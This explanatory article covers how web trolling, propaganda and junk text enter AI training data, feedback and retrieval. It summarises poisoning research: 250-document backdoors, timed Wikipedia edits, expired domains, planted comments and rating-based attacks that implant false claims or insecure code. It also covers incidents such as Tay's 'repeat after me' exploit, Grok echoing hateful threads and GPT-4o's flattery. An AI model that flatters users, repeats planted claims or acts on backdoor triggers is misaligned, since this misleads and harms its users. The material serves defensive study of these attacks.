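# How trolling, propaganda and junk content online affect AI systems, and what robustness to them would take

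## How does bad online content reach an AI system?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer programs that have learned to predict text. Developers train these models mostly on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Many chatbots also fetch live web pages before they answer. Trolls and propagandists can therefore change AI systems' answers, intentionally or not, and so can the sheer volume of worthless text online.

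### From web page to chatbot

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Many developers take their pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive whose October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. Companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums, blogs and posts among the material the company may use, along with data from partner organisations and text from its users and human trainers.

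Most of a raw crawl is useless for training, so developers filter it heavily. Commercial labs rarely publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its open model family Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They used simple rules to remove blocklisted sites, very short or very long pages, text full of symbols or stock spam phrases, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion.

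A classifier then scored each remaining page for quality. Ettinger and colleagues had trained it to distinguish chatbot dialogues and forum explanations, which served as examples of good text, from a sample of ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, whether or not it is true. The score also determines how often a page appears in the training data. In one illustration of the scheme, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are dropped and the highest-scoring 5% appear seven times. A misleading page that reads like a good explanation could end up with more weight than it had on the web.

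Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) in the final Olmo 3 training mix. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for a newer model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, including web pages from as late as October 2025. The paper appeared in April 2026, so text can pass from a web page into a finished model in about half a year.

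Training on this corpus is called pretraining. The program predicts what comes next in a stretch of text and compares its prediction with the actual text. It then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text a little more likely. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could plausibly end with "right", "around" or "back".

The result is a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two main steps. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then produces its own answers, reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

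Once the chatbot is in use, many systems add retrieval. The system searches the web for documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt, and has the model answer based on them (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*). Developers also use some of the users' ratings and conversations in the next round of training.

### Four points of entry

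Outsiders can thus get text or ratings into the system at four points.

| Point of entry | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Anyone who publishes or comments on a page that a crawler saves | The life of the model, and longer if its successor reuses the data | With difficulty; full removal may mean retraining |
| Human feedback | Users who rate answers, and hired trainers | Until a later update changes the behaviour | Yes, by restoring an earlier version, once someone notices |
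| Pages fetched at question time | Anyone whose page the search system finds | As long as the page stays online and ranks well | Yes, by correcting or blocking the page |
| The conversation | The user, and whoever wrote the text that the user pastes in | Usually one chat, longer if the system stores memories | Yes, by starting a new chat or deleting the memory |

Someone without a website can still get text into a training corpus by commenting on other people's articles. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would work. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with short planted texts. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of what survived also passed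 the Olmo 3 filters. Multiplied together, these rates give a 0.13% chance that text planted on a random page reaches the corpus.

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same collection. The filters score each page as a whole, including any comments below the article, so good text around a planted comment can help it pass. The true figure may be lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and some sites have defences against bots that a saved page does not show.

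Bad content is harder to remove from a model than to add. Training spreads a document's influence over the model's weights, so an engineer cannot simply look up the document there and delete it. Graf and colleagues note that fixing the model may require retraining it from scratch. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the pretraining phase took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. Privacy policies reflect the same limit. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* tells users who opt out of training that their data will stay in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

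Harm from feedback is easier to reverse, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause this, and that user ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers. Nobody had tried to sabotage the model. Restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours. The problem was obvious within days, but a slow drift on a single political topic might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

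Web content can reach an AI system faster through retrieval than through training. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index, and ChatGPT-User to open pages when a user's question calls for it. A site owner can block GPTBot and still appear in search answers, and changes to a site's search permissions take effect in about a day. False stories can also get through quickly, especially in a data void, a topic on which few reliable pages exist. Some publishers also write specifically for language models. Common Crawl examined 584,107 "llms.txt" files, which site owners provide for these models, and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are text presented as instructions in order to redirect the model.

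The conversation is the most contained of the four routes, though its content can still end up in training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and even then it may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it. Business customers are opted out by default. Chatbot answers that people post online can also be collected in the next web crawl.

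### Kinds of content, by intent and by truth

A developer who looks only for falsehoods would miss much of the bad content online, because the intent behind a text and its truth vary independently.

Trolling means posting in bad faith to provoke, mislead or sabotage, often for amusement. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours in 2016 because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Defences have to detect trolls by their behaviour, such as many accounts sending the same kind of message at once, because an insult contains no claim that anyone could check.

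Propaganda is coordinated messaging meant to sway opinion in favor of a state or cause, and it can be true or false. A state news agency might report that a new dam opened on schedule and supplies two million homes, without mentioning the villages the reservoir flooded. Every sentence would pass a fact check. Deleting the article would destroy accurate information, and Sadeddine and colleagues remark that a biased article is not necessarily bad in itself. A chatbot serves the reader better if it names the publisher and adds what the article left out.

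When text promotes a product, the writer's commercial interest matters more than the facts in the text. Graf and colleagues wrote test texts of this kind, including one that recommends Citroen over Renault for rough roads. Such a claim is easy to make and hard to refute, so it makes sense to look for reviewers with nothing to sell. Companies have a growing motive to plant such text. Common Crawl tells businesses on its blog that presence in AI training data is becoming as valuable as a high search ranking once was, and it offers marketers a free guide to staying visible in its crawl.

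A joke that is harmless on a forum can be dangerous when an AI system repeats it as advice. Suppose a forum member answers a question about a wet phone with "two minutes in the microwave". Everyone in the thread gets the joke, but someone who reads the same line in a chatbot's list of repair steps could follow it and start a fire. The author meant no harm and the forum had no reason to remove the post, so the check has to happen when the system is about to present the joke as advice.

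Junk data is text of little informational value, such as clickbait and trivial viral posts, written without intent to mislead a model. The headline "You won't believe what this actor looks like now" asserts nothing false, and one such page does no damage, but large amounts of junk are a concern. Quality filters are the usual way to remove it. Simple rules about length or repetition are not enough on their own. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, reports that removing semantically weak text typically takes a trained classifier.

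### Why repetition can pass for credibility

Next-word training has no step for asking who is making a claim and what they stand to gain, as a human reader can. Suppose a sentence about some event appears in the corpus with two endings, and the false ending makes up a share *p* of the cases. If the model gives the false ending probability *q*, its average error is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The formula doesn't include the author's identity or motive, so sixty articles from one ministry count the same as sixty independent accounts.

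Deduplication corrects some of this by removing exact and near-exact copies, but reworded versions of a claim can survive. Developers also disagree about whether copies are a bad sign. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a high duplicate count was a weak signal of good quality. They discarded that signal when they removed duplicates, but a pipeline that kept it might rate a propaganda network's articles more highly because the network syndicates them.

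Models trained on contradictory text often still favour the right answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested when this happens by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) assigned the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, this advantage disappeared. When Krestnikov raised the share of consistent false solutions to 60% of the examples, the model favoured them in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it favoured them in 90%.

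If this carries over to ordinary text, unrelated mistakes by different people partly cancel out, but a coordinated story that many people repeat does not. It may not carry over fully, because Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, the models tested did favour the truth over one consistent false rule of a different construction, and real documents contain clues that arithmetic lacks. Earlier research that Krestnikov reviews found that models facing conflicting documents lean towards formal, well-written text, which helps against trolls but probably not against propaganda from a news agency.

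Developers can deliberately add information about the source, for example by putting each page's web address before its text during training. Two studies found that this makes pretraining more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while topic or quality labels made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that topic labels worked about as well as addresses. The disagreement matters because addresses might offer some protection against bad sources if they help because the model learns which sites to rely on, but might offer none if they help only by sorting documents into groups. Both results concern efficiency, so they don't settle whether addresses offer this protection.

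Post-training can also reward correct answers, and the prompt often names the source when a model is answering a question. But the name may not affect the answer. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), most models of the time repeated untrustworthy sources even when explicitly told to disregard them.

### Attack, pollution and unrepresentative discourse

For anyone who has to choose a defence, it matters a great deal whether the people behind a text were aiming at the model.

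In a deliberate attack, someone places text to change a model's output, and can change tactics when a filter starts to catch it. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who has no access to the developer's systems but can run publicly released filters on a draft and rewrite it until it passes.

Unplanned pollution is false or worthless text that people produce for reasons unrelated to AI and that crawlers collect. It includes jokes, clickbait and propaganda written purely for human readers, even though the propaganda is meant to deceive them. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that troll farms already reach millions of people a month, and that models may take in more of this material than people do, since they process repetitive text that people would stop reading. An operator with no interest in AI has no reason to respond when a developer filters the material out, which should make pollution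 easier to clean up than an attack. If the operator starts mass-publishing articles so that chatbots will repeat them, a practice called LLM grooming, the developer is facing an attack, even if the text itself hasn't changed.

Honest but unrepresentative discourse is harder to call bad. People who post a lot differ from people who rarely post, so a model trained on what they sincerely write can end up skewed toward the frequent posters. Developers add other imbalances. The Olmo 3 pipeline, for example, keeps only English text and gives science and software far more weight than they have on the web. Filtering out lies and bots doesn't correct these imbalances, because the text is honest and written by real people. To detect them, a developer has to compare the corpus with something outside it, such as an opinion survey, and must first decide whose opinions the survey should cover.

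## Can trolls corrupt a system that learns from its users?

It is less certain than people usually assume that trolls taught Tay anything. Later experiments show more clearly how much damage hostile users can do and when a developer can filter them out.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016. It imitated a 19-year-old American woman and was meant to entertain people around that age. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. The company had some reason for confidence, since its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice was already talking with 15 million people on the social network Weibo.

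A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users also found that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me", and used this to make it tweet slurs and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took the bot offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, apologised on the company's blog on March 25.

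Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated sentences at users' request, which involves no learning and leaves the bot unchanged for the next user. But Snopes (2016) quotes another Microsoft statement, which says that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". An IEEE Spectrum article, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, says that Tay absorbed some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. The article's example is Tay's answer to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism."

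That reply was unprompted, but it's weak evidence that Tay learned from trolls. A crude text generator trained on public posts could have strung those names together without help from trolls, and nobody has traced the sentence to something a user told Tay. A report in The Verge, also in the AI Incident Database, cites the same reply and remarks that the bot had no coherent ideology. Tay shows that trolls can make a chatbot say terrible things in public within hours, but it's still uncertain whether they changed the system itself.

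### How reactions become training data

Meta ran a much better documented experiment in 2022, described in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The company put a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down they could pick a reason, such as "rude" or "off topic", and sometimes the bot asked what it should have done better. The researchers collected all this and trained on it later in large batches, so nothing a user typed changed the model immediately.

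BlenderBot 3 made offensive remarks within days of its public demo. Because Meta trained the bot in batches, it can't have learned these remarks from visitors to the demo. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, told critics that such replies were painful to see but that public demos were necessary, in a defence printed by Fortune (2022). Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by then.

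Developers can train on the collected material in several ways. They can train the model to imitate what users wrote, which makes sense only if the user and the bot play similar roles. They can use written corrections as examples of good answers. Or they can use the ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would approve of an answer. The reward model can then score every answer in the logs, including the great majority that nobody rated.

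Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone preferred one to the other, and minimises

−log σ(β[*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)]).

Here *r* is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since this training began, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Because only the gap between the two answers' values of *r* matters, training can succeed by making the rejected answer rarer, even if the preferred one never becomes common enough to appear. A related method, KTO, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs.

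Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot's first three and a half months. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that definition. Paid reviewers judged 75% of users' messages in ordinary conversations to be good, but only 46% in adversarial ones. The hostility was partly due to publicity, as a small advertising test run before the launch and press coverage had drawn far fewer hostile users.

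Imitating these users made the replies worse. When Xu and colleagues added all the human messages to the training data of a smaller version, the share of its replies that their reward model rated acceptable fell from 83% to 79%.

The ratings were more trustworthy than the messages. Reviewers agreed with 92% of the thumbs-up ratings in ordinary conversations and 81% in adversarial ones. But they also approved 77% of the unrated replies in adversarial conversations, so a thumbs-up there added little information. Still, when hostile users complained that a reply was off topic, they were right about as often as other users. Many people who insult a chatbot evidently still rate it honestly, so a developer who discarded all their feedback would lose useful data.

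### Judging the message or the person

A single wrong rating could be a slip, a matter of taste or sabotage, but ten from the same person are more informative. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a developer can use such patterns to separate helpful users from trolls.

The researchers divide the users' labels into several parts. They set one part aside, train a classifier on the rest, and use it to predict the labels they set aside. They repeat this for each part and treat a label as suspicious if the prediction disagrees with it. They can then remove only the suspicious labels, or remove every label from the users who have the most suspicious ones. A combined method removes those users' labels first and then the remaining suspicious labels.

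Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version, which gives each label the score

α *f* + (1 − α) *g*.

In this formula, *f* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and the classifier gives a label a probability of 0.6. The score is 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would keep the label from the first user but drop the same label from the second.

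For the main test, the researchers took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned them to imaginary users, about ten messages each. Half the users were helpers and half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. The researchers then trained a small classifier on 200 of these examples to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The table gives its error rate on clean test data. "Gaslight trolls" are users who submit only hard-to-recognise abuse, such as insults without swear words, and label all of it safe.

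| What the developer removes | Helpers only | Half label-reversing trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the bad labels (ideal case) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against trolls who reverse labels, the combined method recovers most of what a perfect filter could. Removing whole users works less well by itself, because even these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly. The combined method catches 83% of the bad labels, but nearly half of the labels it removes are correct. When there are no trolls, it raises error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

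Gaslight trolls defeat every filter in the study, and most filters make the problem worse. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The filter checks each user against what it has learned from everyone, so it works only if someone else has labelled similar messages honestly. Consistent errors misled Krestnikov's small models in a similar way.

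Removing unreliable users helped less on real ratings than in the simulation. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot users, and it classified 80.7% of replies correctly. Removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. Sabotage may have been rarer among the real raters, and carelessness and honest disagreement may have caused most of the errors. Paying for careful labels helped much more. A reward model trained on about 23,000 labels from paid reviewers reached 88.8%, although there were four times as many user ratings. Combining both sources gave 89.2%.

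Retraining improved Meta's chatbot. Reviewers judged 94.4% of replies from the retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. To train it, the researchers combined the reward model with an updated safety classifier and dropped positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Training on ratings didn't make the model safer, however. In the most hostile conversations, a smaller version trained on reward-model scores gave safe replies 60% of the time, slightly less often than before. Separate training on when to decline a topic, and when not to, raised the figure to above 99%.

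### Planting a claim with ratings

The trolls in Meta's study spoiled a classifier's labels. A more ambitious attacker might want a model to tell everyone a particular falsehood. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could achieve this with prompts and ratings alone. Their simulated attacker can't write the model's answers, only reward a false one when the model produces it.

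The main experiments used an open 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public feedback dataset. One planted claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. Before the attack, the model chose the false claims about invented things in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would not have noticed the attack.

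Adding extra ratings from honest users gave little protection. With 100 of the attacker's ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the attacker's ratings all favor the same change, while ordinary ratings concern other matters and don't counteract it. If that holds at larger scales, the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share. But 10,000 ratings is few for a commercial product, and the experiment doesn't show what happens among millions.

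Multiple-choice questions also make the attack look stronger than it is, because a user who simply asked the chatbot a question would seldom have seen the false claim. When the researchers asked open questions such as "What is a wag?", the model gave its old answer in nearly every configuration, including one where the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. The false claim appeared only in a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, where it showed up in 16% of answers.

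Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skip a standard security check, and after only 200 such ratings the model wrote programs like this in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The researchers explain that the model could already write such code and the ratings only had to make it do so more often, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had learned. If they are right, planting a new fact is harder than strengthening an existing behaviour. A political lean might be closer to an existing behaviour than to a new fact, although Hillel and colleagues didn't test one.

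The training method also seems to matter. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, the planted claims appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but both figures are far below 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited effects with DPO, even though its attacker could write the answers as well as the preferences. The attack aimed to make models express a negative view of AI whenever it came up, and 10% of the preference pairs were hostile. The behaviour appeared in 30% of cases in one model and 7% in another. The paper suggests that DPO taught the models to rank the hostile answer above the alternative without making them likely to write it, which fits the formula given earlier.

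A real attacker would face further obstacles. The developer would have to train on ratings from the product in question, and enough of the hostile ratings would have to remain after sampling and filtering. The attacker would then have to wait for the next round of training to learn whether the attack had worked. One person could submit 200 ratings in an afternoon, but user-level scoring is good at spotting that many similar ratings from one account. Spreading them over many accounts would weaken both that defence and any averaging method that caps each account's influence. A claim about something obscure might get past the filter, as gaslight trolls do, because no honest user has rated anything similar. Hillel and colleagues didn't test their attack against such a filter, so it isn't known how well the attack would work against one.

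### Do large developers still train on what users send?

Large developers no longer train directly on raw user input, which reduces the risk from trolls but doesn't eliminate it. Commercial chatbots don't need to update their weights in the middle of a conversation, and batch training gives a developer time to remove bad data. Training a reward model on users' ratings, then using it to label the training data, also helps. In the tests on the smaller BlenderBot, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings produced replies that the researchers' main reward model classified as good 85.1% of the time. The figure was 89.5% when they first trained a separate reward model on the same ratings and used it to label all the replies. A reward model smooths out random errors in the ratings, but it can still learn the wrong lesson from ratings that are consistently false.

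Some AI systems do learn from their users. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some of their users' chats, and OpenAI used user ratings to train the overly flattering GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, said in July 2025 that the millions of users on the social network X helped it find where training could be improved and update the model, CBS News reported. That could mean xAI trains on users' posts, or only that users report problems and engineers fix them.

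These disclosures establish that user data enters training, but they don't reveal how many ratings go into an update, how much those ratings count relative to paid labels, or whether the company scores the trustworthiness of individual raters. Those are the details an attacker or a defender would care about most. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

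Better troll detection wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's flattery. The users who rewarded it were presumably sincere, and a filter that removes ratings from people who disagree with everyone else would have kept theirs.

### Grok, July 2025

Trolls can still cause problems for a chatbot that isn't trained on user input if it reads their posts before it answers. Grok replies publicly on X, often in the middle of other people's arguments. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler".

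At about 6 p.m. that day, according to PolitiFact, Grok described the posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration". A chatbot's explanation of its own malfunction is not especially reliable, and xAI later gave a different one. In iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blames an update to code that runs before the language model and is independent of it. The update was active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay lasted, and during that time outdated code made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

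The company also tested Grok with parts of its instructions removed and identified three passages that had caused the behaviour. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced them on his blog. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

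By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to prioritize matching the thread over its other rules. If earlier posts contained hate speech, Grok reinforced it instead of refusing or answering responsibly. A troll could set the tone of the next reply with a hateful post in the right thread, without having to teach the system anything. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

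This explanation comes from xAI, which has an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model, but it is plausible because the behaviour began and ended with an update. On this account, xAI shares responsibility with the trolls, because it wrote the line about political correctness and chose to have Grok match its surroundings. Different instructions would have given the same hostile posts much less influence. Grok had not learned from the posts, so there was no training data to clean. The company removed the old code and reorganised the system.

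The episode left viral jokes about "MechaHitler" on the web, and these caused another fault in xAI's new model, Grok 4. xAI reported the fault a few days later, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the jokes and answered "MechaHitler". The company changed the model's instructions again, but it couldn't remove the jokes from the pages that other chatbots search.

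## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

The amount depends on what the attacker wants. A few hundred pages can teach a model to react to a rare phrase, and this number hardly changes with the model's size. Changing the opinion a model gives ordinary users seems to take far more text, and in the most relevant experiment most of the effect disappeared during post-training.

Planted text can give a model a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. It can also be used for belief manipulation, which makes the model favour a claim in ordinary use and so affects everyone who asks about the topic. A propagandist would mostly want belief manipulation, but the most widely quoted number, 250 documents, comes from an experiment on backdoors.

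### Getting planted text into a dataset

Early research on data poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could already edit the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could alter the data.

One way to plant content is to buy expired web domains. Some datasets, mostly collections of captioned images, are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put up different images. The researchers estimated that control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, would cost at most $60. They bought a few such domains, served no images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images,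 or 0.00025% of a dataset, made an image model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. This attack doesn't work on text that Common Crawl has already saved, because the archive stores the pages themselves.

The other way uses the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. Wikipedia makes these twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a false edit to land just before an article is copied. The edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it within minutes, as often happens with vandalism. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits to test this, and they expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They also looked for signs that someone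 had already used the expired-domain attack on two image datasets, and found none.

### Poison that outlasts post-training

Planted text might not affect the finished assistant, because post-training could overwrite what the base model learned from it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison, and then post-trained them on clean data.

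The researchers tried four attacks. Three were backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its own prompt and so leak private instructions, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, used planted dialogues that favoured one product over a competitor or made a false comparison, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

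Every attack except the one on harmful requests had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. In the belief experiment, the models leaned towards the planted answers on questions that hadn't appeared in the poison. But the researchers tried smaller amounts of poison only with the gibberish attack, their most effective one, which still worked at 0.001%, so it remained unknown how little text would have been enough to plant the beliefs.

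Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their corpus, so false edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia would amount to about 0.27% of the total. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of newer corpora. In the final Olmo 3 mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04% of the tokens, so the same edits would come to about 0.003%. That is still above the share at which the gibberish attack worked, but far below any at which a change of belief had been shown.

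### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, at least for backdoors, the number of planted documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison, since even 0.1% of 20 trillion training tokens is 20 billion tokens.

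Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document consisted of a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

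The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as random text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. In the models trained with 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

This backdoor only made the model write gibberish after a particular phrase. Anyone who left out the phrase would have noticed no difference. The experiment didn't test whether 250 web pages can change what a model writes about a politician or a war, though people often take the result to mean that. In its summary, Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

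The researchers also left open whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate test, they gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small dataset). A backdoor that made one model comply with harmful requests took about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000.

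The formula given earlier for next-word training may explain why clean text does so little to dilute a backdoor. A model's best estimate of an ending's probability is the share *p* of cases in which that ending follows the same context. A made-up trigger appears only in the planted text, where gibberish always follows it, so *p* stays at 1 however much clean text the developer adds.

When a planted claim is about a real subject, other pages may contradict it. Suppose 250 planted pages say that a dam displaced nobody and 4,750 other pages say that it displaced thousands. Then *p* is only 5%, and each additional page that reports the displacement lowers it. If the dam is so obscure that only ten other pages mention it, *p* is 96%. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why a data void would be a much easier target than a famous event.

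### From a comment section to the corpus

Graf and colleagues studied belief manipulation through planted website comments. They estimated how often such comments would reach a training corpus, then trained models on comments of this kind to see what changed. As described earlier, they put the chance that a comment planted on a random page would reach the corpus at 0.13% (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

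The last factor is the share of pages that pass filtering, which has three stages. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed simple rules about length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the pages that passed both stages also passed the quality classifier. Many pages fail the language test because they are in another language, so comments on English sites would be more likely than average to get through.

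At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 comments into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments at all, so the attacker could skip the rest, but many of the remaining sites would require an account. In a broader count, only 23% of pages with a comment system let visitors post without one.

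The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the backdoor experiment. Nobody has shown that so little text can plant even a gibberish backdoor. So while 190,000 attempts would get 250 comments into a corpus, those comments may not be enough to change a model.

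The content of the comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but this didn't significantly improve the odds of passing. That makes sense if the rest of the page determines whether it passes, and it means clever wording gives an attacker little advantage here.

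Evidence now comes from outside the laboratory too. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Some trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and one serves it deliberately flawed text and code. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a public training corpus. They judged 66.5% of the code samples defective, yet 93.6% passed a public filter for training code, close to the 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code. For text from the mazes, a trivial change in punctuation raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

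The filters in both studies evidently check the form of a text, not whether it is correct. Still, these 564 documents are probably less dangerous than 250 designed for a single purpose, because the tools produce many different errors and much nonsense, with no shared message or trigger for a model to learn. Random errors harmed Krestnikov's small models, described earlier, much less than consistent ones did.

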